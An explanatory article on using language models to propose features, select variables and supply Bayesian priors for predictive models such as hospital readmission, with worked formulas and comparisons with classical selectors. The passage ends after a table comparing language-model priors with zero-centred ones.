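# Language models as a source of candidate features and concepts for machine learning, and how far their proposals can be trusted

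## Features, concepts and priors, and what a language model can supply

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to continue text from enormous collections of human writing, and in the process they learn much of what people have written about medicine, house prices, birds and genes. Anyone who builds a predictive model needs this kind of knowledge to decide which measurements to include, roughly how strongly each should count, and what else would be worth measuring. Specialists have traditionally supplied it, slowly and at some expense. For several years researchers have been asking language models instead, and some of the answers have been useful, while others have been irrelevant or false.

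One example is predicting hospital readmission, meaning a patient's return to hospital within 30 days of going home. In the United States this happened 3.8 million times in 2018, at an average cost of $15,200, according to Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*. A hospital that could predict who will return could phone those patients or keep them a day longer. For each past patient, it has a table of laboratory values, such as sodium and creatinine, and the notes that doctors and nurses typed during the stay. It also has a record of whether the patient came back, which is the label, the thing to predict. The hospital fits a model on some of these patients and keeps the rest as held-out data, to test the model on patients who weren't used to fit it.

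A feature is a quantity that the hospital computes for every patient and feeds to the model, such as the last creatinine value before discharge or the number of admissions in the past year. A concept is a feature defined by a phrase or question that a person can understand. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. No simple formula can compute that value from the text, so a person or a model has to read the note and assign it, which is called annotation. There are also endless possible concepts to try. Feng and colleagues point out that even "smoking status" has close variants, such as whether the patient has quit, or substance use more broadly.

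### Why prior knowledge matters most when data are few

A prior is what someone assumes about a problem before seeing the data. It may be a probability distribution (the coefficient for creatinine is probably 0.3, give or take 0.2) or a restriction (such as leaving out hair colour). Elicitation means getting priors from a person or a language model in a form that a statistical method can use.

In a dataset with forty patients and two hundred columns, some column will correlate with readmission by chance. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical algorithm that finds a link between the length of people's commutes and their favourite colour. A person would dismiss this link at once, but most learning algorithms can't, because they use only the numbers in a column and not its name. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all predictive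 algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible way the data could arise. So an algorithm that succeeds in one hospital does so because some assumption it makes happens to suit that hospital.

For a single coefficient the arithmetic is short. Let m be the prior guess and τ² the variance attached to it, b the estimate from the data alone, n the number of patients and σ² the variance of the noise. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

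w·m + (1 − w)·b, where w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²).

If σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.05, the guess carries half the weight with 20 patients, a fifth with 80, and about one per cent with 2,000.

A poor guess does harm in the same small samples where a good one helps. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) report that using a guess that misses the true coefficient by δ beats having no prior information as long as n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ². With the numbers above, a guess that misses by 0.3 helps at every sample size, and one that misses by 0.5 helps only up to six patients. In their experiments on a breast cancer dataset, guesses from Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the log-loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident errors, from 0.279 to 0.247 at 20 cases, but the gain had disappeared by 80 cases.

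Samples that small are common in medicine, where a label can be expensive. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) used home sensors to detect urinary infections in people with dementia, and each label required analysing a urine sample. With priors from a language model, the classifier needed only about 15 labels to match the peak accuracy of a classifier without those priors, and reached it 220 days earlier in the study.

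### Concept bottleneck models

Notes and images, unlike laboratory values, cannot go straight into a regression. A neural network can take them in directly, but nobody can then follow how it gets from words or pixels to a probability. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015), a study of pneumonia risk and 30-day readmission, describes the usual tradeoff, in which neural networks and boosted trees predict well but are hard to understand, while logistic regression is easy to understand but often significantly less accurate. The concept bottleneck model is meant to be both accurate and easy to understand.

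*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea in the form that most later work uses. A concept extractor g, which may be as opaque as any other neural network, takes the input x, here the discharge notes, and outputs k scores, one for each concept on a list. A simple function f, usually a linear layer, computes a weighted sum of the scores and turns it into a prediction. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the prediction only through the k scores.

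Suppose the list has three concepts, with invented weights: frequent past admissions (+0.6), substance dependence (+0.8) and a booked follow-up appointment (−0.5). The constant is −2. A patient with frequent past admissions, substance dependence and no appointment has a sum s of −2 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −0.6, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns into a probability of 35 per cent. A nurse who knows that an appointment has been booked can change that concept's score from 0 to 1, which lowers the probability to 25 per cent.

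The nurse's edit changes the prediction, but it does not show how booking an appointment would affect the patient. Koh and colleagues note that swelling may predict arthritis very well even if causing swelling would not give anyone arthritis.

They also distinguished the accuracy of the concept scores from that of the final prediction. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model used ten findings that radiologists grade, and it predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an unrestricted network (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species it did somewhat worse, and even its best version misnamed 19.9 per cent of the birds, against 17.5 per cent for the unrestricted network. The bottleneck can therefore have little effect on accuracy, but it takes a lot of labour because someone has to annotate every training case for every concept. Skirzyński,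 Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used the same bird photographs, whose concept labels contain errors and gaps.

Researchers turned to language models because of that shortage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a "label-free" method in which a language model writes the list of concepts, a filter trims it, and a vision-language model replaces the human annotators.

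A vision-language model relates pictures to text. Most of this work relies on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors in the N true pairings point in similar directions and those in the N² − N false pairings do not. Each batch had 32,768 true pairings and therefore over a billion false ones.

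The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v)/(|u||v|). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a chest X-ray became (0.6, 0.8) and the phrase "fluid in the lungs" became (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real vectors have far more components, but the calculation is the same. Adding a new concept only requires typing a phrase.

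Similarity scores are a rather vague measure of whether a concept is present. Feng and colleagues point out that a person asked whether a blue bird has a grey breast answers 0, while a similarity score might be 0.2. Such in-between values can contain information about the label that isn't part of the concept's meaning, a problem known as leakage.

### Four jobs for a language model

A language model needs the least material when it chooses among variables already in the table, and the prompt doesn't have to include any patient's record. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave the model only the names of the variables and a description of the task, and asked, for instance, how important "blood pressure" is for predicting "heart failure". Choi and colleagues added a short description of each variable and a few worked answers, then dropped every variable whose probability of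 being relevant fell below a threshold.

Language models also rely mostly on feature names when estimating the size of an effect. Capstick and colleagues ask for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 different wordings of the request. The prompt must also specify the scale, because the effect of one more milligram differs from that of one more standard deviation. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels such as feature_1, Claude Opus 4.7 effectively gave no estimate, returning a mean of zero and a variance of one for every coefficient.

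Proposing a new feature or concept is a more open task, and it helps to show the language model some of the data. Feng and colleagues warn that a language model with no access to data is likely to propose many irrelevant concepts. Their method gives the language model the concepts already in use and phrases from the notes that are associated with the label. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, show the language model pairs of cases that the current predictive model has ranked in the wrong order, and ask for a feature that would separate them. The language model returns about 90 proposals per round, each with a name, a fixed set of values and a description.

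Annotation needs the documents themselves. Barlier and Skrlj use a smaller and cheaper model for it than for writing the definitions, and that model annotates 80,000 rows in half an hour. Annotations can also record uncertainty. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) asked a language model yes-or-no questions about clinical notes. Each feature was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They ran the model on their own hardware, partly because hospital notes are too sensitive to send to an outside company. Annotation errors are harder to contain than bad proposals, because a bad proposal wastes only one column if a later check removes it, while inaccurate annotation spoils good concepts as well as bad ones.

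Some systems do several of these jobs in one run. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) presents SNOW, a group of LLM agents that propose features, extract them from notes and validate them. SNOW's features reached an AUC of 0.761, compared with 0.771 for clinicians' handmade features and 0.691 for a baseline with neither. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap between SNOW and the clinicians was well inside the margins of error. This result is impressive, but a single AUC cannot show whether every feature behind it is sound.

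### Five tests for a concept

A candidate is a feature or concept that someone has proposed and no check has yet accepted. Five questions bear on whether to accept it:

1. Truth: is the concept true of the domain?
2. Observation: can anyone observe it in the data at hand?
3. Measurement: does the annotation give it the correct value?
4. Prediction: does it help to predict the label on new cases?
5. Use: does the model use it for the reason its name suggests?

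Suppose a language model proposes that asthma protects pneumonia patients from readmission. Asthma is in the records, doctors can diagnose it, and it might well predict lower readmission. Something close to this has happened with deaths from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a model that learned from hospital data that asthmatic patients were at lower risk. They were, because staff treated them quickly and aggressively. As a statement about the disease, the concept fails the test of truth, because the protection disappears without the treatment. The predictions were meant to identify low-risk patients for treatment outside the hospital, where asthmatic patients might not have received the same care. A false concept that predicts always does so through something else, here the extra care, so it cannot quite pass the test of use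 either.

A good concept is unusable if the available data don't record it. Clinicians who worked with Feng and colleagues on a readmission model regarded substance dependence as a real cause of readmission, but the tabular part of the record rarely contains it, so a hospital with only its laboratory table cannot use the concept. Adding the notes often makes it usable. Ghosh and colleagues observe that discharge summaries and full billing data arrive only late in a stay, so a concept that is easy to observe in last year's files may not yet be observable for a current patient.

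McInerney and colleagues report a possible measurement error. Coronary atherosclerosis, the narrowing of the heart's arteries, is a real condition that notes mention. It was one of the strongest features in their readmission model when a language model did the annotating, but not when they used the diagnosis codes from the records. They suspect that the language model inferred the condition wrongly. The codes also contain errors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

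A concept can be true, recorded and correctly measured, and still add little to a model's predictions. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) took disease categories from MONDO, an ontology that arranges diseases in levels. The categories directly linked to a patient's diagnoses helped to predict readmission, but those at the second and third levels contributed negligibly, presumably because they repeated information the model already had. A concept's usefulness can also depend on the hospital and the other features. Demographic features were among the main drivers of the predictions in that study, while *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* attributes about 2.5 per cent of its models' decisions to demographics and about 18 per cent to diagnoses.

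The test of use is the hardest to apply, because a concept can fail it and still seem sound in every other respect. One example is "abnormal potassium during the stay". Disturbed potassium is dangerous, the table records it, the laboratory measures it well, and it may predict readmission. But staff test the patients they are worried about more often, and more tests mean more chances of an abnormal result. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites evidence that the time of day when staff order a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does, since routine samples are taken in the early morning and a test at an unusual hour suggests that staff are worried. A model could be using the potassium concept as a measure of staff concern, and its predictions would then go wrong if the hospital changed its testing routine, even if patients' potassium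 levels stayed the same.

Accuracy on held-out patients from the same hospital would not reveal this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) examined which parts of the input drove the concept scores in early bottleneck models and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts' meaning. The problem remains when vision-language models do the annotation. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared several such systems with expert annotations and found that in many cases the systems predicted the right label from low-quality concepts.

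## Asking a language model which variables matter

Feature selection means choosing among the variables that a table already contains. A hospital whose table has two hundred columns may want only the thirty that best predict readmission, because a smaller model is easier to check and less likely to fit chance patterns. Statistical selectors compare the values in each column with the label. A language model can choose columns using their names and descriptions, even before the hospital has collected any labels. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024) calls this text-based selection and found it effective and robust in tests with models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2.

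### LMPriors

In LMPriors, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, a text to continue. For breast cancer, the text began with a sentence about the task and then listed four variables, each with a description, an answer (Y for important, N for unimportant) and a one-line explanation. For example, "lump size" was marked Y and "patient name" was marked N. The text ended with the name and description of a new variable and a blank for its answer.

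GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so Choi and colleagues could read off its probabilities for Y and N and compute

score = log p(Y) − log p(N).

If Y has a probability of 0.6 and N a probability of 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. They applied their threshold for keeping a variable to this score.

In one test of the method, GPT-3 was shown the combined columns of two public datasets and asked which ones belonged to the task. For three pairings, such as house prices with wine quality, its scores separated the two sets of columns completely. When census data was mixed into a breast cancer dataset, a few census columns got through, but they were ones like age and gender, which a doctor would also consider. In the reverse case, adding tumour measurements to census data lowered the accuracy of income predictions from 89.5 to 85.1 per cent, a difference of five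 people among 114 test cases. Removing the columns GPT-3 rejected brought accuracy back to 89.5 per cent.

Real feature selection is harder than this. The rows of the two datasets were unrelated, so the columns added from the other one were useless for prediction, and they were also plainly off topic. GPT-3 only had to recognise that the alcohol content of wine is not a property of cell nuclei. In a hospital's own table, every column describes the patient and most are medically plausible, and the hospital needs to know which ones improve the prediction.

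Choi and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, predicting from 281 census variables whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 kept 59 of the variables, which raised the accuracy of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) from 0.74 to 0.83. Logistic regression improved only from 0.94 to 0.95, and the lasso, a regression that shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero, also reached 0.95 without using the variables' names.

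### Scores, rankings and sequential choices

Companies often don't reveal the probabilities behind their models' answers, so for LLM-Select Jeong and colleagues used only the text of the answers. They asked in three ways:

- **Score:** the model rates one variable at a time from 0 to 1, without seeing the others.
- **Ranking:** the model sees all the names at once and puts them in order.
- **Sequential choice:** the model adds one variable at a time, and after each addition the prompt reports how well a predictive model with the chosen variables does in cross-validation. This method therefore uses some information from the data.

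With GPT-4, the three methods gave very similar results on 12 of 14 small datasets, so rating variables one by one was usually good enough. The smaller Llama-2 models were less consistent, and the smallest did about as badly as random selection on a dataset of basketball players.

GPT-4 often chose features as well as statistical selectors did. On a dataset of bank customers' credit risk, the average AUC over feature subsets of different sizes was about 0.76 with GPT-4's scores, 0.75 with the best of ten statistical methods and 0.70 with random selection. On another credit dataset, GPT-4 did worse than the best statistical method, with about 0.75 against 0.79. On hospital records with about 3,000 features, it matched one of the stronger statistical selectors.

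It is unclear what the scores measure. When Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it had arrived at 0.6 for "number of times pregnant" as a predictor of diabetes, its reply added 0.5 and 0.2 to get 0.7, then "normalised" this to 0.6 by a division that made no sense. Llama-2 models attributed their scores to Shapley values, a calculation that needs data they did not have. The scores are therefore better used to rank variables than to estimate any particular quantity. *Identifying Key Predictors of Smoking Cessation Success*, which used GPT-4.1 to choose, from variable descriptions, predictors of a year's abstinence, also notes that nobody knows the criteria behind such scores. It still recommends them for designing questionnaires, because at that stage there are no data for a statistical selector to use.

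Li and Xiu (2025), in *LLM4FS*, tested three later models, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, on four datasets. They found the models comparable overall to statistical feature selectors, and slightly worse in some cases.

### A comparison with classical selectors

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, used 18 public datasets. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on ten, used two to choose which version of a trained model to keep, and reserved the other six, with 13 to 80 columns each, for testing. Three of the test datasets were classification tasks (high income, sonar echoes and student dropout) and three were regression tasks (house prices, Parkinson's symptoms and school performance).

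The language models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their prompts contained the column names and summary statistics such as each column's mean, range and share of missing values, but no individual rows or labels. Memar and colleagues also trained two variants of Qwen. For each training prompt, Qwen produced four selections of columns. The reward for each selection was the performance of the resulting predictive model minus a small penalty for the share of columns kept. Training made selections with above-average rewards more likely.

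The classical selectors were the lasso, mRMR (which looks for columns related to the outcome but not to each other), Boruta (which relies on random forests) and the importance scores from XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence. After each selection, an XGBoost model predicted the outcome on five random splits of each dataset. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse than that.

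| Selector | Columns kept | Mean AUC (3 datasets) | Mean R² (3 datasets) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 | 2.67 |
| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 | 3.25 |
| XGBoost importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 | 3.50 |
| mRMR | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 | 3.67 |
| Boruta | 38% | 0.899 | 0.662 | 5.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 | 5.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with two examples | 32% | 0.823 | 0.573 | 7.00 |
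| Qwen, reinforcement-trained (v1) | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 | 7.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without examples | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 | 7.83 |
| Qwen, reinforcement-trained (v2) | 32% | 0.817 | 0.567 | 9.17 |

Keeping every column gave the best mean rank. XGBoost copes well with useless columns, so selection could do little to improve it, and the table mostly measures how much each selector lost by dropping columns. Qwen's largest loss was on school performance, where R² fell from 0.305 with all columns to −0.039. Llama came close to the classical selectors, but it kept twice as many columns as Qwen, so its lead over Qwen may be due to model size, larger subsets or both. Reinforcement learning did not consistently improve the results.

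The classical selectors had an advantage in this comparison because they mostly kept more columns than Qwen and used each complete dataset, including the rows that later served for testing. Memar and colleagues therefore reran them on only the training rows and limited them to about a third of the columns. XGBoost importance still reached an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.799 for the first reinforcement-trained Qwen, and mRMR reached an R² of 0.663, compared with 0.596 for the same Qwen model. Qwen did better only on the Parkinson's data, with 0.888 compared with 0.859 for the best classical selector.

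Five splits are too few to reach statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Even if one selector wins on all five, an exact two-sided test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. However, the classical selectors in the equal-budget test beat the trained Qwen on every split in five of the six datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

The choice of language models is a more serious limitation. Both date from 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B is very small by current standards. GPT-4 is older but much larger, and it did about as well as statistical selectors in Jeong and colleagues' tests. A frontier model would probably choose better than Qwen did, but it is still unclear whether it would beat a classical selector with plenty of labelled rows.

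### How much the names contribute

Memar and colleagues then tested how much Qwen's choices depended on the column names. Qwen selected columns under their original names, under neutral names (an anonymised control), and under shuffled names, with each column given another column's name. The summary statistics stayed the same throughout. The researchers fixed the number of columns selected in all three conditions, because different names can lead a model to select more or fewer.

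On the regression tasks, the mean R² was 0.556 with the original names, 0.196 higher than with neutral names and 0.161 higher than with shuffled ones. The Parkinson's data account for about 70 per cent of the regression gain over neutral names. On the classification tasks, the AUC with the original names was only 0.016 higher than with neutral names and 0.008 higher than with shuffled ones.

On the house-price data, neutral names lowered R² by only 0.03, but shuffled names lowered it from 0.886 to 0.542. Qwen kept choosing many of the same names, which now belonged to different columns, and it selected none of the columns it had originally chosen. A hospital with outdated or incorrect column names could have the same problem.

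Names can still matter for classification, despite the small effect here. Jeong and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4, replacing the names with labels such as "feature_1". Across their seven classification datasets, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.66, below the 0.73 from random selection. GPT-4 had only the names to use, while Qwen also had summary statistics. Memar and colleagues also hid the outcome's name in all three conditions, so Qwen had to choose predictors without knowing what they were supposed to predict. This probably made the real names less useful than usual.

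### What names cannot show

Two columns may each be good predictors and still be a poor pair, because they contain the same information. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) explains that selectors which consider only relevance tend to choose highly correlated features. The mRMR method avoids this by scoring a set of columns as

(mean association with the label) − (mean association between pairs of columns in the set).

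Suppose that the last creatinine value has an association of 0.40 with readmission, the highest creatinine value 0.38 and the number of past admissions 0.30. The two creatinine columns have an association of 0.95 with each other, and the number of past admissions has an association of 0.10 with each. The creatinine columns are the most relevant pair, but their mRMR score is 0.39 − 0.95 = −0.56. The last creatinine value and the number of past admissions together score 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.

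A language model could guess that two creatinine columns overlap if it sees both names, but not if it rates variables one at a time. It also could not learn from the names alone that two differently named columns in a particular hospital's data contain nearly identical numbers.

Variable names also carry no information about the peculiarities of a dataset. Medical texts connect smoking with many diseases, but smoking status is useless as a predictor in a clinic where every patient smokes. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports a similar disagreement between general knowledge and data. A language model ranked 18 variables for predicting death in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. It consistently placed the motor part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness, among the more important ones, but the motor score was among the least important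 in a predictive model fitted to the patients' records. The language model may still have been right about the condition, because the scale also has eye and verbal parts, and the motor score may add little to a fitted model that already uses those.

### Few rows and many well-named columns

Column names, like other priors, should help most when a table has few rows, especially if it also has many clearly named columns. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) studied such a case, kidney injury after heart surgery. They tried to predict the rise in creatinine after the operation in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with over 1,000 columns per patient. The records were unpublished, so GPT-5.2 could not have memorised them.

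GPT-5.2 rated the importance of each column from 1 to 5. Skinner and colleagues turned the rating w of column j into a prior probability that the column matters, leaving the size of its effect to the data:

θⱼ = s · wⱼ^η / (mean of w^η over all columns).

Here s is the share of columns that matter, and η controls how much the ratings count. If s is 1 per cent, η is 1 and the mean rating is 2, a column rated 5 starts with a 2.5 per cent probability of mattering, and one rated 1 starts with 0.5 per cent. If η is 0, every column starts at 1 per cent. The method learns η from the data and gives η = 0 a prior probability of one half, so it can ignore ratings that fit the data badly.

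The ratings reduced the mean squared error of a standard Bayesian selection method, the spike-and-slab model, by about 5 per cent on average. In the full dataset, they also led it to select blood transfusions during surgery, a known predictor of kidney injury that it had otherwise missed. But a variant, the spike-and-slab lasso, had a lower error without any ratings in four of the five groups, and adding them improved it by less than 1 per cent on average. The choice of statistical method therefore made more difference than GPT-5.2's ratings, although the ratings tended to help more when Skinner and colleagues trained on fewer patients.

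How a method uses the model's answers also matters. When Skinner and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for probabilities and put them directly into the spike-and-slab model, the error increased in all five groups. Good probabilities have to reflect how many of the thousand columns matter, as well as which ones. In simulations, they also tested LLM-Lasso, an earlier method that lets highly rated columns enter a lasso more easily. With mediocre ratings, its error was up to 1.64 times that of an ordinary lasso. Their own method did about as well with random ratings as with none.

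### Combining names with a search through the data

Li and Xiu combined the two sources of information by giving o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 about 200 rows of data and telling them to apply standard selectors, such as a random forest. This worked better than asking for scores from descriptions alone. But when Li and Xiu ran the code the models returned, they got the same scores, so the improvement probably came mainly from the random forest rather than the models' knowledge of the variables.

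In *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026), Wang, Agrawal and Fu made fuller use of that knowledge. Their method is a search by reinforcement learning, in which a program goes through the columns and decides whether to select or skip each one. Before each decision, OpenAI's GPT-4o gives the column a score between 0 and 1, which makes the program more or less likely to select it. After the decision, GPT-4o judges whether the column is relevant and adds something to those already selected. The program then receives the reward

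R = λ · R_data + (1 − λ) · R_LLM,

where R_LLM is GPT-4o's judgement and λ sets the balance between the two parts. R_data is the improvement in predictions on validation cases, minus penalties for the number of columns and for the correlation between them. The data thus supply the information about redundancy that names lack. If GPT-4o's advice repeatedly conflicts with the validation results, the method gives it less weight.

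Wang and colleagues tested this on 17 datasets, several of which had more than a thousand features. Their method had an average rank of 1.41, compared with 3.53 for the next best. Removing GPT-4o made the results worse on all 17. On a chemical toxicity dataset, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 95.1 per cent, and on a regression dataset with 2,371 features, the error rose from 0.47 to 0.61. Querying GPT-4o slowed each step, but the search needed fewer steps and took less time overall than a comparable search without it.

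Some of the differences are small, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for them. They also did not run an anonymised control. A few of their datasets, such as Pima diabetes, are popular benchmarks that may have been discussed in GPT-4o's training text, so some of its good advice may have come from memorised information about those datasets.

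## Asking a language model for the size of effects

To estimate how strongly each chosen variable should count in a regression, researchers ask a language model for a mean, which is its best guess at the coefficient, and a standard deviation, which should show how uncertain that guess is. The prompt that Zou and Liu used is typical. It tells the language model to act as an expert statistician who cannot see the data, describes the dataset, and lists each feature with a short description. It also says that the features and the outcome are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.3 means that a case one standard deviation higher on the feature is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher on the outcome. The language model replies with a sentence of reasoning for each feature, followed by the numbers.

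Suppose the outcome is the length of a patient's next stay, and the language model gives the coefficient of creatinine a mean m of 0.3 and a standard deviation τ of 0.2. A regression on n patients alone gives an estimate b with variance σ²/n. If the features are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is the weighted average from the first section. It is the centre of the posterior, the updated distribution for the coefficient, which is again a bell curve (a Gaussian), with variance

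1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

The posterior mean weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The guess of 0.3 has a precision of 25. With 20 patients and σ² = 1, the data's estimate, b = 0.6, has a precision of 20. The posterior mean is then (25 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.6)/45 = 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

When features are correlated, matrices replace the single numbers. If X is the table of features, y the outcomes and S₀ the matrix of prior variances, the posterior mean is (S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹(S₀⁻¹m + Xᵀy/σ²). For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, the posterior has no exact formula, so software approximates it, often by drawing thousands of samples from it.

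### How wrong a guess can be and still help

If m is wrong by δ, it adds a bias of w·δ to the estimate, where w = σ²/(σ² + nτ²) is the weight of the guess. In return, chance variation in the sample has less influence, because b counts only for 1 − w. Using the guess lowers the expected squared error, or leaves it the same, when

w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n ≤ σ²/n.

The right-hand side is the error from the data alone. Moving the second term to the right and dividing by w gives wδ² ≤ (2 − w)σ²/n. Dividing by w again and writing w out in full gives δ² ≤ σ²/n + 2τ², which is the rule n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ² from the first section.

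With σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, a guess that misses by 0.4 never increases the expected squared error, because δ² is 0.16, which is less than 2τ² = 0.2. A guess that misses by 0.6 reduces the error only when there are six cases or fewer. At 20 cases the expected squared error is 0.050 from the data alone, 0.040 with the better guess and 0.062 with the worse one. The extra error from the worse guess shrinks as more data come in but never reaches zero.

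This rule compares the guess with having no prior at all, which favours the language model. A statistician without a language model would usually centre the prior on zero, which also reduces the influence of chance. Zou and Liu show that, if both priors have the same width, the language model's guess does better only when it is closer to the truth than zero is. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.3 and the guess is 0.7. The guess misses by 0.4, so by the first rule it never hurts, but zero misses by only 0.3 and does better at every sample size. A guess with the right sign therefore improves on zero only if it is less than twice the size of the true coefficient.

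### Ways of asking

AutoElicit, the system of Capstick and colleagues, gets a normal distribution for every coefficient from each of its 100 prompt wordings and uses the mixture of these distributions as the prior. Disagreement between the answers widens the prior because, with equal weights, the variance of the mixture is the average variance of the distributions plus the variance of their means. If three wordings give means of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mixture has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

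*Automated prior elicitation from large language models for Bayesian logistic regression* obtains the prior more indirectly. The language model generates cases and labels them, and a statistical model of those labels supplies the prior, so the language model never has to output a coefficient.

Another method uses the model's next-word probabilities instead of its written answer, as LMPriors does for choosing columns. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model unfinished sentences such as "The impact of age on income is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The score is again the logarithm of their ratio. The mean and standard deviation of the scores over ten such sentences become the prior's mean and standard deviation. Repeating the procedure gives the same numbers, unlike sampling written answers.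 The method works only with models whose probabilities are accessible, and the tests used open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues ran those tests on 15 datasets, training each predictive model on a deliberately unrepresentative part of the data and testing it on a representative part. Their priors did better than AutoElicit's on 11 datasets and better than the standard neutral prior, N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, on 12. On income data, their priors gave an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.514 for AutoElicit's and 0.510 for the neutral prior. They had also used four of the 15 datasets to choose the method's settings. On the other 11, their priors did better than AutoElicit's on eight and better than the neutral prior on eight.

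However, a language model's preference for one word over another does not measure the size of an effect. On data from a power plant, the model correctly favoured "negative" for the effect of air temperature on output, but the mean squared error was 510, compared with 24 for N(0, 1). "Positive" can also mean beneficial rather than increasing, which makes it ambiguous when the outcome is a disease. The method is also fragile. On a stroke dataset, using 15 sentences instead of 10 lowered the AUC from 0.69 to 0.39.

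### Right signs, doubtful sizes

Language models are good at telling whether an effect is positive or negative. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a ChatGPT model for priors on heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three gave the right sign for every variable in both analyses, but the sizes were less reliable. For heart disease, all three greatly overstated the effect of age compared with the regression on the data.

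Riegler and colleagues asked each model for at least two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one weaker, with a confidence score for each set. On heart disease, all three models rated the moderate set higher, with 60 to 65 per cent confidence, but Claude's and Gemini's weaker priors matched the data better. The average divergence between prior and data, which is zero for a perfect match, was 2.15 for Claude's moderate priors and 1.07 for its weaker ones. Gemini's figures were 4.04 and 1.55. ChatGPT's weaker priors did worse than its moderate ones, but only because they were extremely wide and centred on zero, which discarded information the model had already provided.

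### Tests against stronger alternatives

Whether rough sizes are good enough depends on the alternative. In their audit of November 2026, Zou and Liu compared priors from language models with three main kinds of prior centred on zero: N(0, 1), one with a single width for all coefficients estimated from the data, and one with a separate width for each coefficient, also estimated from the data. They fitted models with each prior on 100 random samples of 20 cases and measured the root mean square error on held-out data. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the priors for diabetes and for two versions of a California housing dataset, one with real outcomes and one with simulated outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, supplied those for New York house sales recorded after its training data ended.

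| Dataset | N(0, 1) | Zero-centred, one width from data | Zero-centred, separate widths from data | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, simulated outcomes | 0.714 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.893 | 0.846 |
| New York sales | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.085 | 1.011 |
| California, real outcomes | 2.193 | 2.071 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

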